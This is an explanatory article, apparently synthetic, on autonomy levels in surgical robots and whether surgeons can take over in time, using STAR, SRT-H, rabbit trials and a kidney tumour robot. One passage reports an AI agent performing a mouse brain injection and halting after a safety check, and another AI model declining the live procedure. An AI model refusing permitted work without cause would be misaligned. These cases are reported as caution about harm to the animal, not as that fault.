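# Can surgeons take over from an autonomous surgical robot when something goes wrong?

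## What can surgical robots do on their own, and what does the surgeon still do?

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds, positions or moves an instrument in a patient's body. Surgeons first used one in 1985, to take samples of brain tissue, and robots have since become ordinary hospital equipment. Robots were used in 1.8 per cent of general surgery operations in 2012 and 15.1 per cent in 2018, according to a study cited in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

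Most surgical robots only copy or steady a surgeon's movements. A smaller group can mill bone, remove tissue or position a needle guide without anyone holding the tool. With these robots, the surgeon approves a plan, watches the robot carry it out, and takes over if something goes wrong. How important it is for the surgeon to be able to take over depends on what the robot can do on its own, which varies a lot between machines.

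The most common arrangement is teleoperation. With the da Vinci system, which Intuitive Surgical introduced in 2000, the surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, looks at a camera image and moves two hand controls, and the instruments inside the patient repeat each movement. Yip and Das (2017) point out in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* that the da Vinci hardware could move on its own, although the system was not approved for that use.

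Under shared control, the surgeon and robot act on the same tool at the same time. With the Mako arm for joint replacement, the surgeon guides the milling tool by hand, and the arm resists when the tool reaches the edge of the bone marked for removal. Yip and Das saw little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the tool. They attributed the surgeon's role to the approval process and to how much of the procedure regulators thought safe to give to a computer.

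Under supervised autonomy, the robot moves the instrument and the surgeon oversees it. With AquaBeam, a robot for treating benign enlargement of the prostate, the surgeon outlines the tissue to be removed on an ultrasound image, and the robot then removes it with a high-pressure water jet. The surgeon can stop the jet but does not steer it.

### The six levels

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017; a different Yang) proposed a finer scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. The scale runs from level 0, no autonomy, to level 5, where no human is needed. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) tightened the definitions for surgery, and the table follows that version.

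| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | When there is trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing; there is no robot | Plans and performs everything | The surgeon deals with it, as in any operation |
| 1, robot assistance | Copies, steadies or limits the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement, directly and continuously | The surgeon already has the controls and corrects or stops the movement |
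| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Selects the task, supplies its settings, watches | The robot has no other plan; the surgeon steps in |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for this patient, carries out the approved one and updates it from live data | Chooses or revises the plan, approves it, watches | The robot adjusts the plan where it can; beyond that the surgeon steps in |
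| 4, high autonomy | Picks the best plan, carries it out after approval and makes minor changes on the way | Approves the plan and supervises | The robot may request help but must be able to finish without it |
| 5, full autonomy | Decides on and performs the whole operation | Need do nothing, but may step in | The robot handles it without asking |

The surgeon's role changes most between level 1 and level 2. Yang and colleagues described this as a change from continuous to discrete control, in which the surgeon no longer steers the robot but intervenes at particular moments. Level 3 reduces the surgeon's involvement further. In the 2017 version, a level 3 robot can perform a task "without close oversight", which is hard to reconcile with expecting the surgeon to catch its mistakes.

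Level 4 is odd in another way. Lee and colleagues' definition lets the robot hand over control to the surgeon for a while, or ask for more information, when changes during the operation push its uncertainty past the limit for guaranteed safety. Yet the robot must be able to complete the procedure even if the surgeon does nothing. If it continues alone past that limit, it is no longer guaranteed to be safe by its own measure, and the definition does not resolve this problem. Designs at levels 2 and 3 rely on the surgeon being able to take over, but a level 4 design must not, even though a takeover might improve the result.

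The 2017 definition of level 4 was looser. Yang and colleagues compared the robot to a resident, a surgeon in training, who operates under a senior surgeon's supervision. Senior surgeons sometimes take over from residents, who may well need them to.

Versions of the scale also number the lowest levels differently. The 2017 version counts teleoperation as level 0, since the robot only reproduces the motion the surgeon wants. Lee and colleagues keep level 0 for surgery without a robot and put teleoperation at level 1, so the same da Vinci robot can be level 0 in one paper and level 1 in another.

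### What regulators have cleared

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and identified 49 surgical robots cleared for sale in the United States from 2015 to 2023. They used their scale to grade each robot by its most autonomous function. Forty-two (86 per cent) were at level 1, four (8 per cent) at level 2, three (6 per cent) at level 3, and none at level 4 or 5.

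The three systems at level 3 do different work. TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip implants, Mona Lisa 2.0 proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide, and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants. The level 2 systems vary even more. They include AquaBeam, which removes tissue with a water jet, and Senhance, which can steer its own camera while the surgeon operates. A drifting camera and a stray water jet are not equally dangerous, and Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends more on the procedure than on the level.

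The percentages are shares of robot models, so they do not show how many patients robots at each level have treated. The review's methods could also have affected its finding of no robots at level 4. It covered only devices in the FDA's moderate-risk class, left out robots that work without an incision, such as those that aim radiation beams at a tumour, and relied on one researcher for screening. Only 19 of the 49 robots came with data from clinical testing, including all three at level 3.

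### Automatic or autonomous?

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) dispute that level 4 is empty, arguing in *Surgery 4.0* that surgeons have worked with it for years. They place laser eye surgery there because the lasers cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters and fixed the eye in position. They also include robotic bone milling, and they describe the cardiac pacemaker as level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician in the loop. Their test is whether the machine or the hand performs the step that changes the tissue. They acknowledge that this kind of autonomy is "programmed rather than learned", but they still count it.

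In the 2021 review *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues focus instead on where the plan comes from. They distinguish automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system behaves predictably and can make small corrections as conditions vary, but it fails when they vary too much. An autonomous system can respond to a large change by making a new plan. They reserve level 4 for a robot that interprets scans and live images, devises a plan of several tasks, carries it out and replans if necessary. They knew of no concrete example when they wrote the review.

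The two sides disagree partly because they count different machines. Gumbs and colleagues include radiation robots and pacemakers, which fall outside Lee and colleagues' definition of a surgical robot. But they also disagree about bone milling, which both include. Lee and colleagues grade it at level 3, while Gumbs and colleagues grade it at level 4. Attanasio and colleagues are inconsistent within a single review. They state in their introduction that commercial surgical robots rest "solidly" at level 0, but later present AquaBeam as a level 2 system that has reached the operating room. By their own distinction, AquaBeam is automatic rather than autonomous, because its jet follows an outline that the surgeon has drawn. Many machines labelled as having "task autonomy" cannot replan at all.

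The planning test is the more useful of the two for the question of takeover. If something happens that a machine's fixed plan did not allow for, the machine either stops or carries on wrongly, and a person has to do the rest of the work. Putting that machine at level 4 wrongly suggests that it could finish without help. But Gumbs and colleagues are right that machines that alter tissue with no hand on the tool are already part of routine care, so the debate should not treat them as a future prospect.

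### Where things stand in late 2026

In hospitals, the surgeon still runs the operation, as *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported in September. That month, Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on its da Vinci 5, which lets the surgeon at the console feel how hard the instruments press. This improves teleoperation but does not make the robot more autonomous. Doctors also control most robotic catheters, the thin tubes they steer through blood vessels. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe the existing ones as mostly teleoperated versions of ordinary catheters that add cost and time without a clear benefit for patients. They conclude that some autonomy will be necessary to justify the expense.

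Surgical robots that already operate on patients with supervised autonomy tend to work on targets that hold still or can be imaged throughout the procedure. Bone is the clearest case. Before the operation, software makes a cutting plan from a scan. In the operating room, the team matches the patient's body to that scan, a step called registration. Bone is stiff, so the match can hold while the robot cuts. AquaBeam works on soft tissue, but it uses ultrasound images during the treatment. Bowel, liver and lung are harder because they shift and deform as soon as an instrument touches them, so a plan made from a scan taken before the operation goes out of date.

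Robots for that kind of tissue remain experimental. Researchers test them first on phantoms, which are artificial models, then on ex vivo tissue, outside a living body, and then in vivo, in a living animal or person. Attanasio and colleagues describe a system that felt for a hidden tumour with a probe, cut the surface open, took the tumour out and sealed the wound with glue, without an operator's help. In tests on phantoms, it succeeded in removing the tumour half the time. They also report an in vivo trial in which a catheter steered itself through blood vessels to the heart about as well as a human operator could guide it. They noted that no study had looked at what happens when a suturing robot drops the needle or tangles the thread, a gap that matters a great deal for takeover.

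The soft-tissue robots have since operated on gallbladders ex vivo and on bowel in living pigs. In *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) accept these as achievements under controlled conditions but say they do not establish that a robot can manage an operation or a patient. A robot's appearance does not show how autonomous it is either. Humanoid robots took part in two operations on pigs in the summer of 2026 (ABC News, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026), but a humanoid that copies a surgeon's movements would rank no higher on the autonomy scale than a da Vinci.

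### What a takeover consists of

Takeover means the whole process of transferring control from the robot to the surgeon. Someone must notice that something is wrong, and the surgeon must decide whether to intervene, since an unnecessary interruption can also do harm. Someone must then stop the robot, and the surgeon must continue the operation or repair the damage. Sometimes the surgeon does this by conversion, which means abandoning the robotic procedure and finishing by another method, such as open surgery.

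These parts can be divided between people. Marano and colleagues want every team to settle beforehand who can recognise a failure, who can stop the robot and who can recover the situation. They argue that even a robot that works well is unsafe if those rights are unclear. In their example of routine suturing by teleoperation, the surgeon controls the needle from the console, while the assistant at the bedside can stop the robot and reach the patient immediately. If heavy bleeding hides the surgical field or the robot fails, the surgeon may have to hand over functions to the bedside at once, so someone else may take over from the robot, at least at first.

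A stop button can prevent a wrong movement, but it leaves the operation unfinished. The same is true of what engineers call a safe state, a condition in which the robot can wait without adding harm. Depending on the task, that may mean stopping, holding still or withdrawing. In thrombectomy, a doctor guides a catheter into an artery of the brain and pulls out the clot that is causing a stroke. Yang and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot that steers the catheter under supervision and pauses when it detects a fault, with staff in the room who have learned how and when to intervene. During the pause, the clot would go on blocking the artery until somebody removed it.

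In an experiment on a mouse in the autumn of 2026, an AI agent (a program that plans steps and issues commands by itself) and people divided the work of a brain operation. NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* relays an account posted on X by Gabriel Ocana-Santero, who heads the company Exin Therapeutics. He said he connected the agent to a motorised surgical rig. The agent picked one of 19 gene therapies for epilepsy, worked out where in the brain to inject it and drove the needle. A human surgeon had opened the skull. A veterinarian approved every irreversible step and held an emergency stop that could cut power to the motors.

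After a disconnection, the agent commanded the rig to move to 34 millimetres along an axis that ended at 30. A safety check blocked the movement and the agent halted. The team reset the reference point and had the agent try again, and when that failed it declined a third attempt. The software had detected the fault and stopped the machine, but it did not get the operation going again. People had to find the cause and correct the code. They found that manual movements during an earlier pause had left the controller with a wrong record of the rig's position, an error that came to light only when the robot had control again.

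Ocana-Santero had also tried other AI models. One, Anthropic's Opus 5, completed a dry run with water and graph paper but declined the live procedure, citing the risk to the mouse if the injection was interrupted with the needle still in place. The veterinarian's emergency stop would not have helped, because cutting power to the motors leaves the needle where it is.

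## How often would a surgeon have to step in?

Small experiments on animals and animal organs provide the evidence on how often people step in when robots cut and sew soft tissue on their own. Researchers differ in what they count as an intervention, which can include both nudging a needle and finishing the operation by hand.

### Sewing bowel with STAR

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), developed at Johns Hopkins University, sewed the cut ends of a pig's bowel back together through small incisions, forming a join called an anastomosis (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022, *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*). The review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR operated on four live pigs and spaced its stitches more evenly than expert surgeons did in that controlled setting.

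STAR depended on people from the start. As Knowable Magazine's *Handing the surgeon's scalpel to a robot* describes, someone marked the ends of the bowel with drops of fluorescent glue for the robot to track. A camera system projected a grid of light onto the tissue and used it to build a 3D model, fast enough to follow the bowel as it moved. The software then offered the operator a choice of stitching plans and could check with the operator between stitches. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) calls this "conditional" autonomy, or level 3.

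In tests, STAR completed 83 per cent of the stitches on its own, and a person corrected the other 17 per cent. Justin Opfermann, one of its designers, told Knowable Magazine that most of the trouble came at certain corners, where the robot could not quite find the right angle and needed a little help. The review *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in live animals, STAR placed 66.28 per cent of stitches correctly at the first attempt. The two figures probably measure different things, since the robot can miss at first and then place the stitch without a person's help.

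The second figure also gives a rough idea of the number of stitches. The smallest total that gives 66.28 per cent is 86, with 57 correct, so STAR must have placed at least that many, or about 21 per pig if the figure covers all four pigs. If a person had to correct 17 per cent of them, that would be three or four corrections per bowel.

Opfermann said that newer trials, unpublished at the time, had success rates in the high 90s. Even at that rate, a surgeon would have to step in fairly often. If each of 21 stitches independently has a 97 per cent chance of success, the chance of finishing the bowel without help is 0.97^21, or about 53 per cent. At 83 per cent per stitch, it is about 2 per cent. STAR's faults clustered at corners, so the stitches were not independent and the true figures would differ, but the success rate for the whole join would still be lower than the rate per stitch.

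### How SRT-H corrects itself

A newer robot than STAR, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, needed no corrections from people in eight procedures (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SRT-H*). The system runs on a da Vinci robot and learned by imitating recorded human demonstrations. Axel Krieger, who worked on STAR, was also on the team that built it.

SRT-H performs one phase of gallbladder removal. Two tubes connect the gallbladder to the body: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. A surgeon has to close both with clips and cut them before taking the gallbladder out. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training data, divides this phase into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then clips and cuts the right tube in the same way. Eight of the 17 tasks are returns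 to a starting position, one after each clip or cut.

Two trained models, which engineers call policies, divide the work. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, sets out the cycle:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five most recent images from the endoscope, the camera that shows the surgical field.
2. It produces an instruction in words for the next task, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also produces a corrective instruction and a yes-or-no flag for whether a correction is necessary.
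3. If the flag is off, the low-level policy receives the task instruction. If it is on, the low-level policy receives the corrective instruction instead, for example "move the left gripper closer to me".
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of arm movement.

The robot can recover from errors because its training included them. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the people who recorded the demonstrations sometimes deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. Hansen and colleagues count more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. In one video of the finished system, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and a corrective instruction redirects it to one.

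Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight ex vivo pig gallbladders that were not in the training data, and it completed the phase on all eight. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure, or roughly 48 in all. A person would have had to step in for some of those errors if the robot had not caught them.

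The corrections were less reliable than you would expect from the final score. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy got the flag right 95 per cent of the time but chose the right corrective movement only 70 per cent of the time. The robot can recover from a wrong correction because the policy gets another chance three seconds later, but that would not help if the wrong movement had torn an artery.

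### What people still did

Hansen and colleagues prepared the training organs by dissecting the tissue to expose the two tubes, and a third robot arm held each organ in place. During the tests, SRT-H paused whenever it needed a new clip or a different tool, and a person supplied it. The order of the tasks implies seven pauses per gallbladder, four to load another clip and three to swap between the clip applier and the scissors. "Without human intervention" therefore means that nobody corrected the robot's movements.

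Some press reports overstated what the robot did. ZME Science's headline calls it "a full operation", although the robot did only the clipping and cutting. Krieger encouraged that reading by telling the Guardian that it was "really a full procedure", according to ZME Science. The paper claims only "step-level autonomy", and Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* was more accurate in describing a lengthy phase done "almost autonomously". Other reports credit the work to STAR, a different system that uses a special camera, markers on the tissue and a programmed planner. SRT-H learned from ordinary colour video and needs no markers.

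Krieger told the radio programme Science Friday that a supervising surgeon could always stop the robot, take over and finish by hand. None of the eight cases required this, so the experiment provides no evidence on how well a takeover would have gone.

### What eight successes in eight prove

A fairly unreliable robot could succeed eight times in a row by luck. Suppose it fails in a share p of procedures. The chance of eight straight successes is then (1 − p)^8. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

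p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

A robot that failed 31 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing eight trials in a row without failing. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 31 per cent. It may be much lower, but eight trials are too few to show it.

Counting tasks instead of gallbladders leads to the same upper bound on the failure rate per procedure. Eight procedures of 17 tasks make 136 successes, which puts the failure rate per task below about 2.2 per cent. A robot that failed at that rate on each task would fail in 31 per cent of procedures.

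To show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, the robot would need 299 successful procedures in a row, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. If one procedure failed, the trial would need 473 procedures in total. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take 2,995 successes in a row.

### What the organs on the bench left out

These bounds apply only to cases like the ones in the trial. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10 per cent of organs from the training data for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. If the eight test organs were screened the same way, the 31 per cent bound does not cover patients with such anatomy.

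An organ on a bench does not bleed or move with each breath. The SRT-H team tried the robot on tissue coloured with red dye, which was absent from its training, and reported that it still performed well. That tests whether the software can recognise the tubes when they look different, but real bleeding can hide them completely, and someone has to stop it. The robot's wrist cameras are also too bulky for the ports of keyhole surgery, according to ZME Science.

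A later experiment at Johns Hopkins shows that unfamiliar tissue can lower the success rate. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained several policies to make a single cut on a tube that was already clipped. The best result was 14 successes in 20 attempts on normal ex vivo gallbladders and 10 in 20 on abnormal ones, where the duct and artery had swapped places or people had not fully exposed them. The researchers stopped a trial by hand and counted it as a failure if it ran past 40 seconds or seemed likely to damage tissue.

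These policies learned from phantoms and from videos with estimated movements, so the results do not measure SRT-H's performance. They do show that a policy can perform well on practice materials and badly on animal tissue. One policy trained only on a practice pad picked up a needle from that pad 17 times out of 20, but only once in 20 attempts on pig liver and gallbladder. In the cutting task, Chen and colleagues found that policies trained only on phantoms sometimes targeted the wrong tube, a mistake a supervisor would have to catch before the scissors closed.

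### Live animals

Researchers have also tested learned policies in living animals. At the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), a robot trained in simulation held tissue aside and picked up gauze in a live animal, according to CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025). CUHK's engineering faculty reports that the robot also clipped blood vessels. These are short tasks that assist a surgeon.

Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) reported in January that a robot had operated on a pig "without any human assistance". That claim can't be compared with the others without a record of who prepared the animal, changed the tools or corrected the robot. Press reports described SRT-H in much the same words.

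A more detailed result came from Seoul in September. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a policy on the recordings and tested it on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and a tool that cuts with electric current.

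In three of the four rabbits, the robot went from the first approach to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments, taking 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward joint position, and a safety limit stopped it before the policy had moved anything. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

One of the four operations ended in conversion, although the learned policy did not cause this. With one failure in four attempts, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is about 75 per cent.

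Even in the three successes, the robot relied on the surgeon to press a key to tell it which stage of the operation it had reached. The team had built software to identify the stage from the camera images, but in the rabbits it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 per cent of the time. In simulation, the robot lifted the tissue and reached the cutting site safely in 81 per cent of runs when it was given the correct stage, but in only 25 per cent when it relied on such software.

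Instruments that stray sideways where they enter the body strain the abdominal wall, and the robot limited this movement better than people did. Under the policy, an instrument never strayed by more than 0.84 millimetres. Yee and colleagues had set a safety threshold of 5 millimetres, and every breach that day happened while a person was teleoperating the arms.

Intervention rates can also leave out adjustments to the robot's setup. For the humanoid operations on pigs, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) uses a separate measure for episodes when a robot had to be recalibrated or repositioned relative to the ports. Each episode interrupts the operation, but a count of only wrong movements would not include it.

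### Rarer failures, less practice

As robots improve, the surgeon gets less practice at taking over. A surgeon who supervised 200 operations a year with STAR's rate of correction would step in several times in each operation. If the robot failed in 1 per cent of operations, the same surgeon would take over about twice a year, and if it failed in one in a thousand, about once every five years. The surgeon would also do less of the routine work by hand, though a takeover may require it.

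The remaining failures are also likely to be harder. Engineers can fix common faults such as a poor angle at a corner, and a robot like SRT-H can correct a missed grasp itself, so the surgeon is left with the problems the software could not solve.

Patients could still be better off. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot fails in 10 per cent of operations and surgeons mishandle 5 per cent of the takeovers. That harms five patients in 1,000. If the failure rate drops to 1 per cent and out-of-practice surgeons mishandle 20 per cent of takeovers, two patients in 1,000 are harmed. Surgeons would have to mishandle half of the takeovers from the better robot to harm as many patients as before.

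The experiments on STAR, SRT-H and the rabbits do not show how often surgeons would mishandle a takeover. Larger trials of the same kind would not show it either, because a run of 299 successes contains no takeovers to study. To measure how well surgeons cope, researchers would have to stage faults, much as the SRT-H team did to train its robot, and have surgeons deal with them.

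## How long does a takeover take, and how long is there?

If a robot's tool goes off course, the supervisor has to stop it before it reaches something it must not damage. The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of the fault and the harm. For a moving tool, it is roughly the distance to the structure at risk divided by the tool's speed. A takeover prevents harm only if:

noticing + deciding + stopping < distance ÷ speed

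Noticing lasts from the first sign of the fault until the supervisor realises something is wrong. Deciding lasts from then until the supervisor starts to act. Stopping includes reaching the control, operating it and waiting for the arm to come to rest. The surgeon must then regain control of the operation, which usually takes much longer.

### How fast people react

People respond fastest to a signal they are waiting for. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 0.231 seconds on average, or 0.213 after correcting for equipment delays. They had nothing to decide, and their fingers were already on the button. When people had to tell a target from other shapes and colours, the average ranged from 0.476 seconds in the youngest group to 0.595 in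 the oldest, according to *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*.

Surprise adds to the delay, as studies of drivers show. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) cites a German review of 160 sources, which gives a reaction time of about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to have to brake and 1.0 to 1.5 seconds for drivers taken by surprise. In *Evaluation of Driver's Reaction Time Measured in Driving Simulator* (Čulík, Kalašová and Štefancová, 2022), an animal ran out from behind a tree in front of 30 young drivers. They took 0.73 seconds on average to brake, close to the review's figure for drivers who expect to brake, although they were concentrating on the road and did not expect an obstacle. Road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for safety, according to *Event-Based Safety Indicator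 Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection*.

Drivers take longer still when the car has been steering itself. Paula and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated car that drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel, and none kept the car in its lane. In a second test, the car braked for no reason. Twenty-five of the 32 did not press the accelerator to override the braking, although the researchers had told half the group how the system worked.

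These figures are only a rough guide to surgery. A surgeon may already have a hand on the stop button, which saves time, but a needle straying through soft tissue is harder to spot than a car crossing a white line. One second is therefore a fairly optimistic estimate for an unexpected fault that needs judgement.

Operators who know a robot well can take longer to decide to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised robots moving around a map and stepped in when they thought it necessary. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. A surgeon might do the same with a robot like SRT-H, which gets a new chance to correct itself every three seconds, so waiting for one more attempt could take up to three seconds.

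### A robot that removes kidney tumours

The designers of a kidney surgery robot also calculated that its supervisor would have three seconds to respond. The robot performs the main step of a partial nephrectomy, an operation to remove a tumour and a surrounding layer of healthy tissue, called the margin, while leaving the rest of the kidney in place. Cancer cells on the outer surface of the removed piece suggest that some of the tumour is still in the patient.

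Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, describe the robot in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*. One arm carries a depth camera and a needle that cuts with electric current. The other arm holds the tumour with a vacuum cup. The robot first cuts a ring around the tumour, then works underneath it in slices 3 millimetres apart while the other arm gradually pulls the tumour away.

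Cutting and pulling change the kidney's shape, so the robot takes a 3D image of the surface before each new cut. A neural network trained on simulated operations on that patient's kidney then estimates where the tumour and margin are now.

Kilmer and colleagues used scans of four patients to cast phantoms in hydrogel, a water-based gel that conducts electricity, and tested the robot on them. The phantoms lay exposed, as a kidney does in open surgery. In eight operations, the robot made 77 cuts and removed every tumour without cutting into it. The actual margin differed from the planned 6 millimetres by 1.61 millimetres on average.

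The robot has four layers of protection:

1. An assistant can make the arms reject commands and hold still, using a hand-held control panel, and can unplug the cutting needle.
2. The supervisor can halt the arms by ending the control program on the computer. A controlled stop begins within 2 milliseconds on the cutting arm and 8 on the other.
3. The software limits speed to 2 millimetres per second when cutting or moving inside tissue, 5 when moving close to tissue, and 60 in free space.
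4. The supervisor must approve the plan for each cut before the cutting arm moves. Rejecting it makes the robot take a new image and plan again.

The first layer has two parts because stopping the arm does not switch off the current. A stationary needle keeps heating the tissue it touches while the power is on.

### Does the supervisor really have three seconds?

At 2 millimetres per second, the needle would take 3 seconds to cross a 6-millimetre margin. Kilmer and colleagues present this as roughly how long a supervisor has to respond, but they did not time supervisors responding to a fault.

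The full 6 millimetres is enough even for a surgeon who needs 2.5 seconds to take over. The needle travels 5 millimetres in that time, and only 2 if the surgeon needs 1 second. The calculation also assumes that the needle heads straight for the tumour, but most cuts run alongside it. A needle that veers 30 degrees from that path towards the tumour approaches it at only 1 millimetre per second, so the margin would last 6 seconds.

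The arm also needs little distance to stop at cutting speed. *ARTS* (Ge, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a similar arm travelled after someone pressed a stop button. It travelled 0.72 millimetres when moving at 10 millimetres per second and 7.76 millimetres at 100, about as far as it would have gone in 0.075 seconds without slowing. At cutting speed, that would be about 0.15 millimetres. Reaching the control could take longer than stopping the arm. If the surgeon has to tell the assistant to stop it, the assistant's reaction time adds to the delay.

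The weaker assumption is that the needle starts 6 millimetres from the tumour. An error in the robot's estimate of the tumour's position can use up part of that margin before anything looks wrong. On average, the robot's errors made the margin slightly wider, but some parts of the cut came much closer to the tumour than planned. In the average operation, the closest point was 2.17 millimetres away. The table shows how long the needle takes to cover different distances at the robot's three speed limits.

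| Distance to the tumour | Cutting, 2 mm/s | Near tissue, 5 mm/s | Free space, 60 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm, the planned margin | 3.0 s | 1.2 s | 0.10 s |
| 4.39 mm, after an average-sized error towards the tumour | 2.2 s | 0.9 s | 0.07 s |
| 2.17 mm, the closest point in an average operation | 1.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.04 s |

At the closest point, a surgeon who reacts in 1 second would stop the needle just in time, and one who needs 1.5 seconds would be too late.

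The time available to react also starts only when the supervisor could see the fault. Suppose the robot has misplaced the margin by the average 1.61 millimetres, and the needle has to stray another 1 millimetre before anyone can tell. That leaves 3.39 millimetres, or 1.7 seconds. A supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds would barely stop the needle in time, but one who needs 1.74 seconds, the upper figure from Paula and colleagues' simulator, would not.

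Larger errors could leave the surgeon no time to take over. Kilmer and colleagues normally trim the edges of the kidney in the camera image, where the depth readings are unreliable. When they skipped this step in a test on recorded images, the average error in the position of the tumour's centre rose from 2.13 to 13.16 millimetres, more than twice the planned margin.

In free space, a human supervisor has no realistic chance of stopping a collision 6 millimetres away. At 60 millimetres per second, the tool covers that distance in 0.1 seconds, less than half the time people need to press a button at an expected signal. If the arm behaved like the one Ge and colleagues tested, it would travel about 4.5 millimetres while stopping. They also measured a delay of 0.068 seconds between their camera and monitor, which would make the tool appear about 4 millimetres behind its true position. Those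 distances total about 8.5 millimetres, so even someone who reacted instantly would be too late.

The robot is supposed to move that fast only when it is well away from tissue. Safety at that speed depends on the software locating the tissue accurately, because the supervisor cannot correct a mistake in time.

### When the supervisor cannot see the error

A supervisor can easily miss a cut into a tumour because healthy tissue hides the tumour during the deeper cuts. Kilmer and colleagues note that a surgeon often learns of such a mistake only from the pathology results, hours or days later. By then, cancer cells may have spread or remained in the kidney. In those cases, the first detectable sign comes after the harm, so the surgeon has no time to respond, however slowly the needle moves.

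For comparison, they tested a version of the robot that took only one image, at the start, and assumed that the tumour and margin would keep their shape. It failed on all four phantoms. The supervisor stopped one run because the needle had visibly come too close to the vacuum cup. In the other three, the needle cut into the tumour and nobody halted the arm, although the speed limit was the same. The researchers may have let bad cuts continue in order to measure the result, so these runs do not prove that the supervisor missed them. But they show that a slow needle and a stop control are not enough to prevent this kind of error.

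Kilmer and colleagues regard approval of the plan as the main protection against an unintended cut. The robot waits while the supervisor compares its estimate of the anatomy with the real kidney, so reaction time does not matter. Supervisors rejected 20 plans in the eight successful operations. Two operations needed no new plans and one needed eight. People also had to reattach the vacuum cup three times. All 77 cuts succeeded, with at least 23 human interventions, none of them an emergency stop.

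Supervisors rejected plans when the estimate differed substantially from what they could see. But a 2-millimetre error in the position of a hidden tumour might look plausible on the screen, and the supervisor would then approve a dangerous cut.

### What slower cutting costs the kidney

Halving the cutting speed would double the response window, but it would also make the operation longer. In a partial nephrectomy, surgeons usually clamp the kidney's blood vessels before they cut, and the clamp has to stay on while they remove the tumour and repair the kidney. The longer the kidney goes without blood (a period called warm ischaemia), the more damage this does.

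The robot took 12 minutes on average to remove a tumour. A kidney surgeon who operated on the same four phantom designs took 3 minutes and 46 seconds, and also removed every tumour without cutting into it. The phantoms had no blood supply, so the extra time did no harm in the experiment.

In a patient, it could matter a great deal. Suppose the surgeon wants the clamp off within 25 minutes. The robot's average time would leave 13 minutes for the repair, compared with 21 after removing the tumour by hand. If the robot's cuts add up to 400 millimetres, slowing it from 2 millimetres per second to 1 would increase the cutting time from 200 seconds to 400. The robot would then take 6 seconds instead of 3 to cross the planned margin, but the kidney would go without blood for another 3 minutes and 20 seconds, leaving less than 10 minutes for the repair.

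Each extra second of response window adds cutting time, in seconds, equal to the length of the cuts divided by the width of the margin. In this example, that is 400 ÷ 6, or about 67 seconds.

A wider margin would also give the supervisor more time, but it would remove more healthy kidney. The robot already removed 11.6 cubic centimetres of tissue, compared with the surgeon's 5.2.

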